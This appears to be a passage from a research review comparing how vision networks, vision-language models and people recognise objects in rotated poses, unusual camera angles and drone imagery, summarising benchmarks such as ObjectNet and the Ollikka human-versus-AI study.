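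Alcorn and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses in the retraining. The added pictures all had a grey background, unlike the ImageNet photographs, and showed only 30 objects, so the network may have been able to recognize them without learning their shapes. The added pictures also included only one object per category. In Cooper and colleagues' airplane experiments, transfer to unfamiliar orientations improved as more objects were shown from all sides, so retraining with many buses might work even though retraining with one failed.

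### Thirty-eight networks and one rotation at a time

Abbas and Deny (2022), in *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses*, removed most of the ambiguity about distance by keeping each object at a fixed distance. They centred it in the picture and turned it around one axis at a time in steps of 2 degrees. They used 17 objects, including an airliner, a tank, a rocking chair and a hammerhead shark, on three backgrounds: two photographs of suitable places and a plain grey. Of the resulting 27,540 pictures, the 1,683 in which the object was within 10 degrees of upright served as the baseline.

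The 38 networks included convolutional networks, vision transformers and three versions of CLIP. On average, their accuracy was 29.5 percentage points lower on the unusual poses than on the upright ones. The smallest drop was 14.5 points, for the large network Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2, and the largest was 45.5 points. Abbas and Deny had kept only objects that ResNet-50 recognised more than 90 per cent of the time when upright, so nearly all of this loss comes from the rotation.

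Accuracy was lowest at 90 degrees for rotations out of the picture plane. This agrees with the theory, since a half turn often brings back a similar outline. Rotations within the picture plane were slightly easier for most networks, and the best networks handled them well at every angle.

The experiment can't rank yaw, pitch and roll because Abbas and Deny defined the axes separately for each object and left out turns that produce ordinary views. For example, they didn't turn the upright truck to face different directions, because that would only show its front, sides and back.

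When the objects turned around all three axes at once, accuracy fell by another 6 to 16.5 points compared with a single axis. When their size varied as well, the networks scored between 24.5 and 78.2 points below their results on upright objects, and the best reached 75 per cent. Multiplying a network's accuracy on rotated objects by its accuracy on shrunken ones predicted these results well for most networks. A network that is right on 80 per cent of rotated objects and 70 per cent of small ones should be right on 0.8 × 0.7, or 56 per cent, of objects that are both. This rule also helps explain Alcorn and colleagues' very low figure, since their random poses combined three rotations with changes in distance and position.

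Most of the weaker networks did better when only the object turned than when the whole picture turned, which suggests that they relied partly on the background. The strongest networks did better when the whole picture turned, and better still on unusual poses when plain grey replaced the natural background. Abbas and Deny suggest that a mismatch between object and background, such as an upside-down truck on an upright road, causes these networks to make errors.

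### How much a larger training set helps

Training set size made the clearest difference in Abbas and Deny's results. Networks trained on ImageNet's roughly one million photographs did worst on the unusual poses. Those trained on a 14-million-picture version of ImageNet did better, and the best networks were trained on 300 million pictures or more.

But these networks differed in other ways too. EfficientNet-L2 and a smaller relative, EfficientNet-B7, trained on the same 300 million pictures. EfficientNet-L2, with 480 million adjustable weights, did best, while EfficientNet-B7, with 66 million, did no better than many networks trained on much less data. The SWAG family of networks trained on 3.6 billion Instagram pictures, twelve times as many, and still didn't beat EfficientNet-L2. One possible reason is that both EfficientNets, unlike SWAG, trained on artificially rotated and slanted pictures.

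CLIP did worse than the other networks with very large training sets, perhaps because it had no additional training on ImageNet's labels. Its accuracy improved slightly when the text descriptions included words such as "upside-down" or "flipped". Those descriptions worked less well than the usual general ones on upright objects, so a user would need to know in advance that an object was in an odd position.

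Some of the remaining errors look strange to a person. EfficientNet-L2 mistook a cannon at 90 degrees for a harp and a tank for a shield. Other errors are understandable. A jeep seen from below, for example, could be almost any car. Abbas and Deny had no human scores to show how many errors were of this kind.

### Photographs with a controlled pose

All the test pictures so far were renderings. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) used photographs that 5,982 paid online workers took in their own homes. A phone app named an object, such as a chair or a teapot, and a room to take it to (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom). It then displayed a box with marked faces, turned to one of 50 rotations. The worker lined up the object with the box and photographed it from above, at 45 degrees or from the side. The app selected the room, rotation and viewpoint at random, so a classifier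 could no longer rely on a chair standing upright on a living-room floor.

The workers took 95,824 photographs, and Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 after checking each one by hand. These cover 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories. Workers matched the requested rotation only to within about 20 degrees. Barbu and colleagues released no training pictures, and their licence forbids using the collection to adjust a model.

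Barbu et al. (2019) tested six ImageNet classifiers from 2012 to 2018 on ObjectNet. On the categories the two datasets share, accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. The newer networks did better on both datasets, but the gap stayed large.

Barbu and colleagues say that each of the three controls lowers accuracy, so rotation alone doesn't account for the drop of 40 to 45 points. The design has 600 combinations of rotation, viewpoint and room (50 × 3 × 4) but an average of only about 160 photographs per kind of object, so most combinations are missing for any given kind. The photographs of one kind also usually show different individual items in different homes.

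### Cropping the photographs

Borji (2021), in *Contemplating real-world object classification*, argued that the original test mixed two tasks. ImageNet photographs usually show one object close up, while a photograph taken in a kitchen may also contain a kettle, a chair and a row of jars. A classifier that answers "kettle" may correctly name an object in the picture but still be marked wrong because the target was a different object. Borji drew boxes around the target objects in all 18,574 photographs from the shared categories and gave the classifiers only the contents of the boxes.

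Accuracy on the cropped pictures was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported for the full ones. Borji's code produced lower scores on the full pictures than the original test had, and cropping raised those lower scores by 20 to 30 points. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27 to 70 per cent. Even if 30 points were added to the original results, the classifiers would score at least 15 points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

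Cropping removes other objects but also makes the target larger, so the gain doesn't measure the effect of clutter alone. Viewpoint doesn't explain all of the remaining 15 points either. Borji found photographs with wrong labels, objects partly covered by the hand holding them, and dimly lit objects that people also struggled to recognise.

The newest scores are much higher. *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) gives results for CLIP and two similar models after additional training. The best was a version of MetaCLIP, which scored 91.25 on ObjectNet and 95.75 on ImageNet, a gap of 4.5 points. A version of CLIP scored 88.12 and 94.60. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 2019 accuracies. The ImageNet scores are well above the 88.55 per cent that the best network in Abbas and Deny's collection reached with its first answer, which suggests that the 2026 paper used a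 more lenient measure. The gap between each model's two scores is more informative, and it is far smaller than 40 points.

ObjectNet may also have become an easier test over time, because its photographs have been online since 2019 and some may be in the training data of models that use pictures from the web. Barbu and colleagues anticipated this and put a one-pixel red border around every picture so that developers could search for copies in their training data.

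### CLIP's accuracy from different sides

Average scores can hide large differences between views of the same object. In *Active Open-Vocabulary Recognition*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested CLIP on computer models of objects in 55 categories, each rendered from 144 directions around it. CLIP was right on 23.8 per cent of the views on average. Its accuracy from the best direction for each category was about 64 per cent, 40.1 percentage points higher. The simplicity of the computer models partly explains the low average, but every view of an object came from the same model, so poor modelling alone can't explain the difference in accuracy between views.

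Fan and colleagues found nearly the same gap in simulated rooms, where the camera circled 4,659 objects at a constant height. CLIP labelled 26.8 per cent correctly from a random position and 40.2 points more from the best one. The gap in the rooms is somewhat inflated because they chose the best position separately for each object, so one correct label from up to twelve positions was enough, even if it was lucky. As a practical remedy for robots that can move, Fan and colleagues trained a program to choose the next viewpoint and combine what CLIP extracted from each. This raised accuracy on the computer models from 29.6 to 53.3 per cent.

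Michalkiewicz and colleagues looked for the bad views without using labels at all. For a view v, they took all the views u within a small distance r of it and calculated:

instability of v = (1 ÷ number of neighbouring views) × sum of d(f(v), f(u))

Here f(v) is the list of features that the model produces for view v, and d is the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity that CLIP uses to compare images with texts. As an invented example, if a view of a sofa has two neighbouring views at distances of 0.02 and 0.04, its instability is the average, 0.03. For a painting seen edge-on, the distances might be 0.30 and 0.34, giving 0.32. Michalkiewicz and colleagues called a view unstable if its score was above the 97th percentile for that model and dataset. This definition makes about 3 per cent of views unstable in every case, so that share doesn't measure how common bad views are.

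They applied the formula to nine models and two collections. One consisted of renderings of 8,200 household products from 72 directions each, and the other of frames from videos that people had taken while walking around everyday objects. They then divided the unstable views into accidental and rare ones, as the theory section described. CLIP's results were:

| CLIP's accuracy | Stable views | Rare views | Accidental views |
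|---|---|---|---|
| Products, first label | 40.2% | 22.5% | 0.8% |
| Products, top five labels | 68.7% | 42.6% | 3.0% |
| Video frames, first label | 78.6% | 68.5% | 48.4% |
| Video frames, top five labels | 93.8% | 90.5% | 75.5% |

For the products, Michalkiewicz and colleagues preferred the top-five figure because many product categories overlap. It counts an answer as right if the correct label is among CLIP's five best matches. Picking five of the collection's 103 categories at random would be right 4.9 per cent of the time. CLIP scored lower than that on accidental views, at 3.0 per cent, which means it consistently ranked other labels higher.

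But CLIP's features still contained useful information. Michalkiewicz and colleagues trained a simple classifier on them with 80 per cent of the objects and tested it on the rest. Its top prediction was correct for 89.6 per cent of stable product views, 74.0 per cent of rare ones and 63.2 per cent of accidental ones. The last figure is surprisingly high for pictures that hide the object's structure, probably because few kinds of product look like a thin strip, so a classifier trained on this catalogue can label a strip "wall art" and often be right.

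Part of the fall from 68.7 to 3.0 per cent may come from the kind of object rather than the camera angle. Flat objects such as paintings have accidental views more often than side tables do, so the columns probably contain different mixtures of products. The video frames don't isolate the effect of camera angle either, because their "accidental" group also includes objects that were briefly blocked from view.

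The loss of accuracy on rare views depended heavily on the model. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP trained on a very large collection of web pictures, fell from 99.9 per cent on stable views to 99.1 per cent on rare ones. DeiT III, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, fell from 96.1 to 74.6 per cent. Both were tested with the same kind of trained classifier on the video frames. All nine models lost accuracy on accidental views, where SigLIP dropped to 81.2 per cent. SigLIP's broader training data may have helped with the rare views, but the two models also differ in size and training method.

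### Newer encoders and larger camera movements

In *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (December 2025), Lilova, Bibo and colleagues tested seven encoders, networks that turn pictures into features, on real photographs of objects such as sofas, toilets and toy cows. The task was segmentation, in which a program outlines the object by labeling each part of the picture. They first stored the features of small patches from photographs taken at certain reference angles, along with each patch's correct label. For a photograph from a new angle, the program found the 30 most similar stored patches for each new patch and combined their labels. The encoders had no additional training, so the result depended on whether an object's features stayed similar as the camera moved.

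The score is the area where the predicted and true outlines overlap, divided by the area that either covers, averaged over 15 kinds of object and the background. In the easiest setting, the stored photographs were at 0, 30, 60 and 90 degrees, and the new ones were halfway between those angles. In the hardest setting, all the stored photographs were at 0 degrees, and the new ones ranged from 15 to 90 degrees.

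| Encoder | Easiest | Hardest | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.809 | 0.773 | 4% |
| DINOv2 | 0.763 | 0.728 | 5% |
| CLIP | 0.755 | 0.701 | 7% |
| DINO | 0.782 | 0.686 | 12% |
| SigLIP2 | 0.564 | 0.481 | 15% |
| C-RADIOv2 | 0.653 | 0.506 | 23% |
| TIPS | 0.667 | 0.462 | 31% |

DINOv3, one of the newest encoders tested, lost little even with a single reference angle. But CLIP lost less than SigLIP2, a much later model of the same type, so newer encoders weren't always better. Lilova and colleagues credit the DINO models' training, which uses no labels or captions and teaches a network to produce similar features for altered versions of the same picture. The test can't confirm this explanation because it compared only seven encoders, which differ in many ways.

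In the hardest setting, every encoder lost accuracy fastest over the first small camera movements and more slowly at larger angles. TIPS was the only one to lose more than 10 per cent of its original score in a single 15-degree step, between 15 and 30 degrees. In Abbas and Deny's experiments, by contrast, performance was worst at 90 degrees, but the tasks also differ, because outlining a sofa with the help of stored pictures doesn't require the network to name it. Lilova and colleagues also measured only the total angle between two camera positions, which doesn't distinguish moving the camera around the sofa from moving it above the sofa.

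Encoders did worse on a harder task in *Same Space or Not* (2026), which presents four views of a scene, one of which contradicts the others, for example because an object has moved or two objects have changed places. A fixed rule picked the view whose features were least similar to the rest, and this counted as the encoder's answer. Nine versions of CLIP and four vision transformers were right on 19 to 22 per cent of 1,000 questions, where guessing would give 25 per cent. The encoders scored at most 10 per cent when two objects had changed places. Apparently the camera's movement often changed the features more than the contradiction did. However, the rule is a crude way to use the features, and these are older encoders.

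### Rendered pictures and real ones

A renderer can turn a bus by 2 degrees without changing anything else in the scene. It can also show a fire engine from underneath, a view that is rarely photographed. Abbas and Deny needed this control to locate the low point at 90 degrees. Barbu and colleagues used real photographs, taken by thousands of workers who followed a guide drawn on the phone's screen. They couldn't set the rotation of an object such as a teapot more precisely than about 20 degrees, and they had to leave out anything too large or dangerous to move.

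Alcorn and colleagues used photographs to check whether the classifier's errors on renderings would also occur with real objects. In 56 pairs of a photograph and a rendering in the same pose, Inception-v3 gave both the same label 71 per cent of the time. They also collected 150 internet photographs that the network mislabelled, then rendered the same kinds of object in the same poses. The network mislabelled 98.3 per cent of the renderings based on photographs of unusual poses. When the photograph resembled an ordinary ImageNet picture, it labelled about 45 per cent of the renderings correctly, so something other than pose probably caused many of the errors on those photographs.

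Photographs also include surroundings that may help or mislead a network, and they show only poses that occur in the physical world. Abbas and Deny tested their 38 networks on about 10,000 frames from videos of real objects, such as benches, toasters and bicycles. Accuracy was on average 5.2 points lower than on ordinary photographs of the same categories, compared with 29.5 points lower for the renderings. Four networks with very large training sets did almost equally well on the video frames and the ordinary photographs. These results don't prove that the renderings exaggerate the problem, because the people filming walked around the objects and, as Abbas and Deny point out, may not have captured the stranger views.

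Estimating an error rate for a phone or a rescue drone would also require knowing how often each view occurs in use. Random rendering makes a bus standing on its nose as likely as one on its wheels, and ObjectNet's app assigned every rotation equally often, so neither resembles what a camera on a hillside records. None of these experiments tested pictures of whole people. Barbu and colleagues excluded people from ObjectNet for privacy reasons, and the closest substitute in Alcorn and colleagues' collection was the pair of jeans.

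## People and machines compared on the same unusual views

Some of the errors that Abbas and Deny found, such as those on a jeep seen from below, may occur because the picture contains too little information to identify the object. Testing people on the same pictures can show which errors come from the network instead. If people can identify the object, the picture contains enough information and the network failed to use it.

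*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) compares people and machines on the same unusual views. *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published it in 2025.

### Fifty-one objects with two answers each

The test used 3D models of 51 objects from ImageNet's categories, including a canoe, a violin and a stretcher. Ollikka and colleagues rendered each object without a background, upright and in 180 random rotations. They tested the rotated pictures on EfficientNet-L2, the network that had done best in Abbas and Deny's ranking. For each object, they kept one rotated picture that EfficientNet labelled correctly and one that it got wrong. EfficientNet labelled six objects correctly in all 180 poses, so those objects had only one rotated picture each. That left 51 upright pictures and 96 rotated ones, or 147 in all.

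Each picture came with two possible answers, the correct label and a wrong one that EfficientNet had scored highly. The wrong answer was "hair slide" for the canoe that EfficientNet recognised and "toaster" for the canoe it missed. Choosing between two labels is much easier than naming an object without options, and a random guess is right half the time.

The 24 observers were students in Finland. Twelve saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other twelve for 150 milliseconds. A mask of flickering coloured noise then replaced the picture for half a second to interrupt further processing in the brain, and after that the two labels appeared. Each person saw each object in only one pose, because recognising an object once makes it easier to recognise from other sides. The observers then repeated the test on the same pictures with no time limit and with the labels on screen from the start,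 and took 2 seconds per picture on average.

For the five vision networks, the answer was whichever of the two labels the network scored higher. The seven vision-language models received the picture and both labels, and six of them answered in words. The scores were:

| | Upright | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
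| Five vision networks (average) | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 98.0% | 96.6% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| SigLIP | 98.0% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4 (vision preview) | 100% | 79.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 92.2% | 45.8% |

With unlimited time, people did as well on rotated objects as on upright ones, so nearly all the pictures contained enough information to choose the right label. The vision networks' score fell by more than 30 percentage points to 67.1 per cent, about what a network would get if it recognised a third of the pictures and guessed on the rest. The same networks scored between 91 and 100 per cent when the objects were only 10 degrees from upright, so the artificial look of the renderings can't explain the drop.

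Claude 3 Opus identified 44 of 96 pictures correctly (45.8 per cent), four fewer than the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so the shortfall could be luck. Ollikka and colleagues also counted any answer that matched neither label as wrong, which lowers a score further.

### Pictures chosen with a network's help

Almost half of the rotated pictures were in the test because a neural network had mislabelled them. Networks tend to share errors, so the comparison might be unfair to the other networks. Ollikka and colleagues raised this objection, and their main reply is that the gap between people and networks remains on the pictures that EfficientNet labelled correctly. People were almost 100 per cent right on those, while SWAG, the best of the five vision networks, was right on 82 per cent. This is a strong reply, since pictures that one network recognises should be easier than average for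 other networks.

They add that they didn't have to search hard for failures, because EfficientNet fails on 14.5 per cent of random poses. They take this figure from Abbas and Deny, who report it as the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from upright to unusual poses. The drop is close to the failure rate only if accuracy on upright objects is near 100 per cent, but a rough figure is enough for the argument.

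The selection of pictures exaggerated the average gap between people and networks. The five networks scored 80.0 per cent on the pictures that EfficientNet got right and 54.2 per cent on those it missed, which made up 47 per cent of the rotated set. If the missed pictures had made up 14.5 per cent, the networks' average would have been 0.855 × 80.0 + 0.145 × 54.2, or about 76 per cent. That is still more than 20 points below the score of people with unlimited time.

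Neither reply addresses the wrong answers that people could choose from. EfficientNet also supplied these, so they were plausible errors for a network, but a person can easily rule out "toaster" for a canoe. People might have scored lower if the wrong answers had been objects that people tend to confuse.

### Why people need time

When people saw an image for 40 milliseconds, they were about as accurate on rotated objects as the vision networks. With 150 milliseconds, they scored 19 points higher on rotated objects and 8 points higher on upright ones, although the upright score had little room to rise. In 1985 the psychologist Pierre Jolicoeur also found that rotation slows recognition. The time people needed to name a sketch of an everyday object increased in proportion to its rotation from upright.

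Ollikka and colleagues discuss several reasons for this. The brain may need time to accumulate evidence, because coarse and fine details reach the visual cortex at different times and a longer look averages out noise. Feedback within the visual system may also help. For roughly the first 80 milliseconds, signals mostly travel forward from one visual area to the next, before later areas begin to send signals back. A mask after 40 milliseconds would interrupt that feedback.

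Other brain regions, including those that direct eye movements, also exchange signals with the visual system. These exchanges start at least 150 milliseconds after the first glance, so they could help explain the rise from 88.4 to 98.9 per cent but not the earlier rise from 69.8 to 88.4. The experiment recorded only people's answers, so its results don't distinguish between these explanations.

The last rise may also have simpler causes. In the test without a time limit, people saw the labels alongside the picture and had already glimpsed it once. Ollikka and colleagues expected the earlier glimpse to make a negligible difference.

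*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of viewing time and of reading the question first separately. In an online test, 100 people answered 960 questions about pictures. Accuracy was 8.8 points higher when people could look for as long as they liked than when they had only 80 milliseconds. Reading the question first added another 5.2 points with unlimited time, but only 1.8 points with 80 milliseconds. Some of the improvement in the rotated-object test may therefore have come from seeing the labels early. The exact figures don't apply to that test, because the *HumanVQA* pictures came from general benchmarks and mostly weren't about unusual poses.

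The viewing conditions also affected whether models appeared better than people. Of the 20 vision-language models that Kang and colleagues tested, 13 scored higher than people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds, but only 6 scored higher than people who read the question first and had no time limit. Yet in their review of 101 papers that introduced such benchmarks, about half included no human score, and only one gave a time limit for its human participants.

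Many of the pictures that people got wrong after seeing them for 40 milliseconds showed an object, such as a corkscrew or a violin, with its long axis pointing towards the viewer. A camera directly above a standing hiker has the same kind of view.

### Whether hurried people make the same errors

Two observers can have the same accuracy and still fail on different pictures. To compare their errors, Ollikka and colleagues used a measure called error consistency, or Cohen's kappa (κ):

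κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were unrelated. A κ of 1 means they fail on exactly the same pictures, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance.

Suppose a person and a network each correctly identify 70 of the same 100 pictures. By chance, both would be right on 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, of the pictures and both wrong on 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09, so the expected agreement is 0.58. If they are both right on 55 pictures and both wrong on 15, the observed agreement is 0.70, and κ is (0.70 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or 0.29. Two networks with the same accuracy that are both right on 64 pictures and both wrong on 24 have a κ of 0.71.

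Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a simple interpretation for observers with equal accuracy. A value of 0.29 would result if the network copied the person's success or failure on 29 per cent of the pictures and succeeded or failed independently on the rest. *LAION-C* (2025) reports values between 0.15 and 0.45 for vision models and people in its own test.

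Klein and colleagues also warn that κ can't be high when the two accuracies are very different. People with unlimited time scored 98.9 per cent on rotated objects and the networks 67.1 per cent. With those scores, κ can't exceed 0.04, even if the network also fails on every picture people miss. Ollikka and colleagues used the answers of people who had 40 milliseconds, whose accuracy was much closer to the networks'.

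They found that the networks' errors were more consistent with one another than with people's. The difference was statistically significant, but the test overstated the evidence by treating 10 pairs of networks and 20 pairings of a network with a group of people as independent, although they all came from the same five networks and four groups. The study also used only 96 rotated pictures. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials and list this study among those that gave no confidence intervals for κ. They found that even with 400 trials, the interval is about 0.2 wide. People's errors at 40 milliseconds were also less predictable than the networks', and random lapses reduce agreement with any other observer.

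The five networks did 26 points worse on the pictures that EfficientNet had missed than on those it had recognised. People showed no significant difference between the two sets, even at 40 milliseconds. This also suggests that hurried people do not err as networks do, since the pictures EfficientNet missed should otherwise have been harder for them too.

Errors on individual pictures suggest why people and networks differ. All five networks labelled a rotated stretcher as a matchstick, while most people identified it correctly after seeing it for 40 milliseconds. Ollikka and colleagues think that the stretcher's thin legs resemble matchsticks but that its overall structure rules out that answer. Most people failed to recognise a jellyfish, whose outline could also be a lampshade at a glance, but the networks recognised it, perhaps from the fine pattern on its body.

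Ollikka and colleagues conclude from such examples that hurried people rely more on overall structure and networks more on details. This agrees with the finding that older networks can still recognise many pictures that have been cut up and shuffled. But they reached this interpretation after the fact, from a few pictures, and they say that a proper test would have to vary texture and structure separately.

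Kang and colleagues also compared models' errors with those of people in each viewing condition. The errors of CLIP and similar models, which process the picture and the text separately, overlapped most with those of people who had only a glimpse, but the overlap was modest, and the models' low accuracy alone could account for most of it. The errors of models that process the picture and the question together were more like those of people who looked at their own pace, and for the most accurate models the overlap was greater than accuracy would predict. Even so, the highest κ between a model and people was about 0.4, compared with 0.63 between one person and the majority of the others.

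### Explanations for Gemini's result

Gemini 1.5 Flash scored within about a point of people with unlimited time, possibly because it could use the answer choices. A vision-language model can take both labels into account while it processes the picture, much as an unsure person might look again after reading "stretcher" and "matchstick". The vision networks could not do this, because they score all 1,000 ImageNet labels the same way whatever the two choices are.

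However, the choices can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 3 Opus also had them and did no better than guessing. SigLIP scored each label separately against the picture, with no chance to revise its answer, and did about as well as GPT-4o.

The other possible explanation is that Gemini was trained on more pictures, on more pictures of rotated objects, or perhaps even on images of these particular objects, since the 3D models were publicly available online. Ollikka and colleagues couldn't settle the matter because the companies publish too little about how they train these models. A test with newly made objects would rule out the possibility that Gemini had already seen them in training.

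Small differences between the models' scores mean little, because the wording of the question also affects them. On the pictures that EfficientNet missed, a different wording lowered Gemini's score from 95 to 91 per cent and raised GPT-4o's from 76 to 78. Swapping the order of the answers had no effect.

### Naming an object and judging its orientation

These models date from 2024 or earlier, and no one appears to have published results from the same naming test on the leading models of 2026. Researchers have instead tested whether newer models can judge an object's orientation, which is a different ability from naming it.

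Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Rotated, but How Far?*, used photographs of 73 products on a turntable, taken every 5 degrees. They tested 12 models, and GPT-5.4 had the highest average score:

| Question | GPT-5.4 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Has the object turned between two pictures? | 97.9% | 100% |
| Which picture shows a given side, such as the back? | 75.9% | 100% |
| Was the turn small, medium or large? | 53.1% | 88.9% |
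| Exactly how far did it turn? (multiple choice) | 34.6% | 56.5% |
| Which picture shows the object after a given turn? | 37.5% | 87.2% |

The model could detect that an object had turned but was often wrong about how far. Random guessing would be right a third of the time when the choices were small, medium and large turns. In three open models that Wang and colleagues examined closely, 92 to 100 per cent of answers about exact angles were 0, 90 or 180 degrees. The same bias appeared when the models received no pictures, so it probably comes from text.

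Tasnim, Nichols and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Isn't Orienting*, tested 24 models on 33,656 questions about 67 kinds of object and found similar weaknesses. They marked the object with a box so that difficulty in finding it would affect the scores less. The best model correctly answered 54.2 per cent of the coarse questions, such as whether a car faces the camera, and 45.0 per cent of those about precise angles.

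The models may fail to use information that they already have. *Why MLLMs Struggle to Determine Object Orientations* (Gopinath, Krishnaswamy and Draper, 2026) examined the features that four open models compute from a picture. A linear formula fitted to those features estimated the rotation to within 3 degrees on average, although the models' own answers were poor. The test was easy because the formula had trained on the same picture at neighbouring angles, often only 1 degree away. Wang and colleagues tested their formulas on products that weren't in the training data, and the formulas still did better than the models' answers on the question about small, medium and large turns.

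Training can improve the answers. He and colleagues trained several open models on rendered pictures with known camera positions. One of them, Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, gained an average of 60 percentage points across three kinds of question about the object and the camera, partly because the original model often refused to answer.

Newer models have also improved quickly on some spatial tasks. In *MultiView-Bench* (2026), which requires models to combine several views, scores on a three-dimensional task ranged from 2.0 per cent for GPT-4o to 63.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. *FlowBench* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2 per cent on questions about which objects are closer or further left, compared with 87.2 per cent for people. The people and the model answered different sets of questions, so the exact gap is uncertain.

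Changes of viewpoint remain difficult for many open models. In *4MT-VLM* (2026), models had to identify a place shown in an earlier picture. When the viewpoint stayed the same, accuracy rose from 25 to 65 per cent as model size increased from 2 to 38 billion parameters. When the viewpoint changed, none of the 14 open models exceeded 31 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Turning the whole picture can also cause errors. *Toward Comprehensive 3D Grounding* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to judge orientation. When the picture was turned by 90 degrees, the model's error around one axis rose to about 84 degrees, which suggests that it relies on scenes being upright.

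### Visual errors in the strongest models

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent general evidence. It tested 18 models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, on 544 questions that are easy for people, in 136 groups of four similar questions. More than half of the questions include a picture. They cover tasks such as counting objects, following arrows and judging which object is in front, but not naming objects in unusual poses.

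The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each. On this stricter measure, the five models averaged 85.8 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest at 92.4 per cent. Astra's single-try accuracy was 97.8 per cent, so if its errors had been spread evenly at random, it would have got all 16 answers right only about 70 per cent of the time. Its errors were therefore concentrated on certain questions, where trying again often doesn't help.

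Across all 18 models, errors in visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31 per cent of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23 per cent). An AI model assigned these causes, and a second model chose the same cause in 84 per cent of cases. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had failed, so the results don't show how often a user would encounter these errors in everyday use.

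*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) classified 8,573 wrong answers from 24 models and attributed 20 per cent of them to misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role. It doesn't report how many of these involved an unusual camera angle.

More reasoning did little to correct the visual errors that Kelly and colleagues found. When they reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its score on the stricter measure fell by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following tasks but by only 3.1 points on visual ones. People in the rotated-object test scored 29 points higher with unlimited time than with 40 milliseconds. The difference may be because people could keep looking at the object, while the models used the extra time to generate text and had no tools for enlarging part of the picture.

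## Tests on images taken from drones

Drone pictures show whole people from above, but they differ from street-level photographs in more than the camera angle. People look smaller, the background is grass and rock instead of streets and walls, and the light may be poor. A low score on drone pictures therefore isn't enough to show that the angle caused the errors.

### The drop from ground pictures to drone pictures

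In their 2025 survey, Nguyen and colleagues compared two standard detectors' scores on ground and drone datasets. VisDrone is a large collection of pictures taken by drones flying at 30 to 100 metres. Cascade R-CNN's average precision was 50 per cent lower on VisDrone than on MS-COCO and Pascal VOC, two collections of everyday photographs. Faster R-CNN's average precision was 30 per cent lower on TinyPersons, which mostly shows crowded beaches. Most people in TinyPersons measure between 20 and 32 pixels, and some measure only a few.

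Nguyen and colleagues attribute the drop to flight altitude and camera characteristics. They list nine difficulties of aerial pictures, including low resolution, overhead views, motion blur, uneven light and haze. Their comparison measures how hard drone pictures are overall, but it can't separate the drop by cause, because the datasets show different scenes and partly different kinds of object.

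### Flight height and camera pitch

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *RSLiveBench-UAV*, asked 30 vision-language models 35,491 questions about vehicles in drone pictures of ten scenes. They recorded the height and pitch (the downward angle of the camera) for every picture, and for 12 of the models they broke down the average score on eight tasks by these two measures. All 12 scored lower when the camera pointed straight down than when it pointed 30 degrees below the horizontal. Ten scored lower at 80 to 120 metres than below 40 metres. GPT-6-Astra, the best model overall, scored 11.8 points out of 100 lower at the steeper pitch and 15.8 points lower at the greater height.

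These averages cover more than recognition. Two of the eight tasks involved identifying a vehicle's make and model, but others involved determining the weather, the time of day or the drone's position. The height comparison also relies on few questions for some tasks. The task of finding the nearest or farthest vehicle had only nine questions in the highest group, so one answer could change a model's eight-task average by about 1.4 points.

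Trained detectors show the opposite effect of pitch. In *More Clear, More Flexible, More Precise* (2025), Ye, Tang and colleagues introduced CODrone, a set of 10,004 drone pictures taken at three heights and two pitches. They trained 22 detectors on half of the pictures and tested them on another 30 per cent. Averaging their results over the 22 detectors gives:

| Flight height | Camera 30° below horizontal | Camera straight down |
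|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 39.1 | 43.3 |
| 60 m | 38.8 | 45.7 |
| 100 m | 32.6 | 44.3 |

The scores are average precision as a percentage, with a required overlap of 0.5. Views from straight above scored higher than slanted views in 64 of the 66 comparisons, and the other two were nearly tied. Greater height clearly lowered the scores only in the slanted views.

Distance explains only part of this. When the camera points 30 degrees below the horizontal, the centre of the picture shows ground twice as far away as the ground directly below the drone, so objects there look half as long. But the score is still 6.6 points higher with the downward camera at 60 metres than with the slanting camera at 30 metres, even though both are 60 metres from the ground at the centre of the picture. Ye and colleagues suggest that objects hide one another less when seen from above and that perspective distorts them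 less. The upper part of a slanting picture also shows ground much farther away than the centre.

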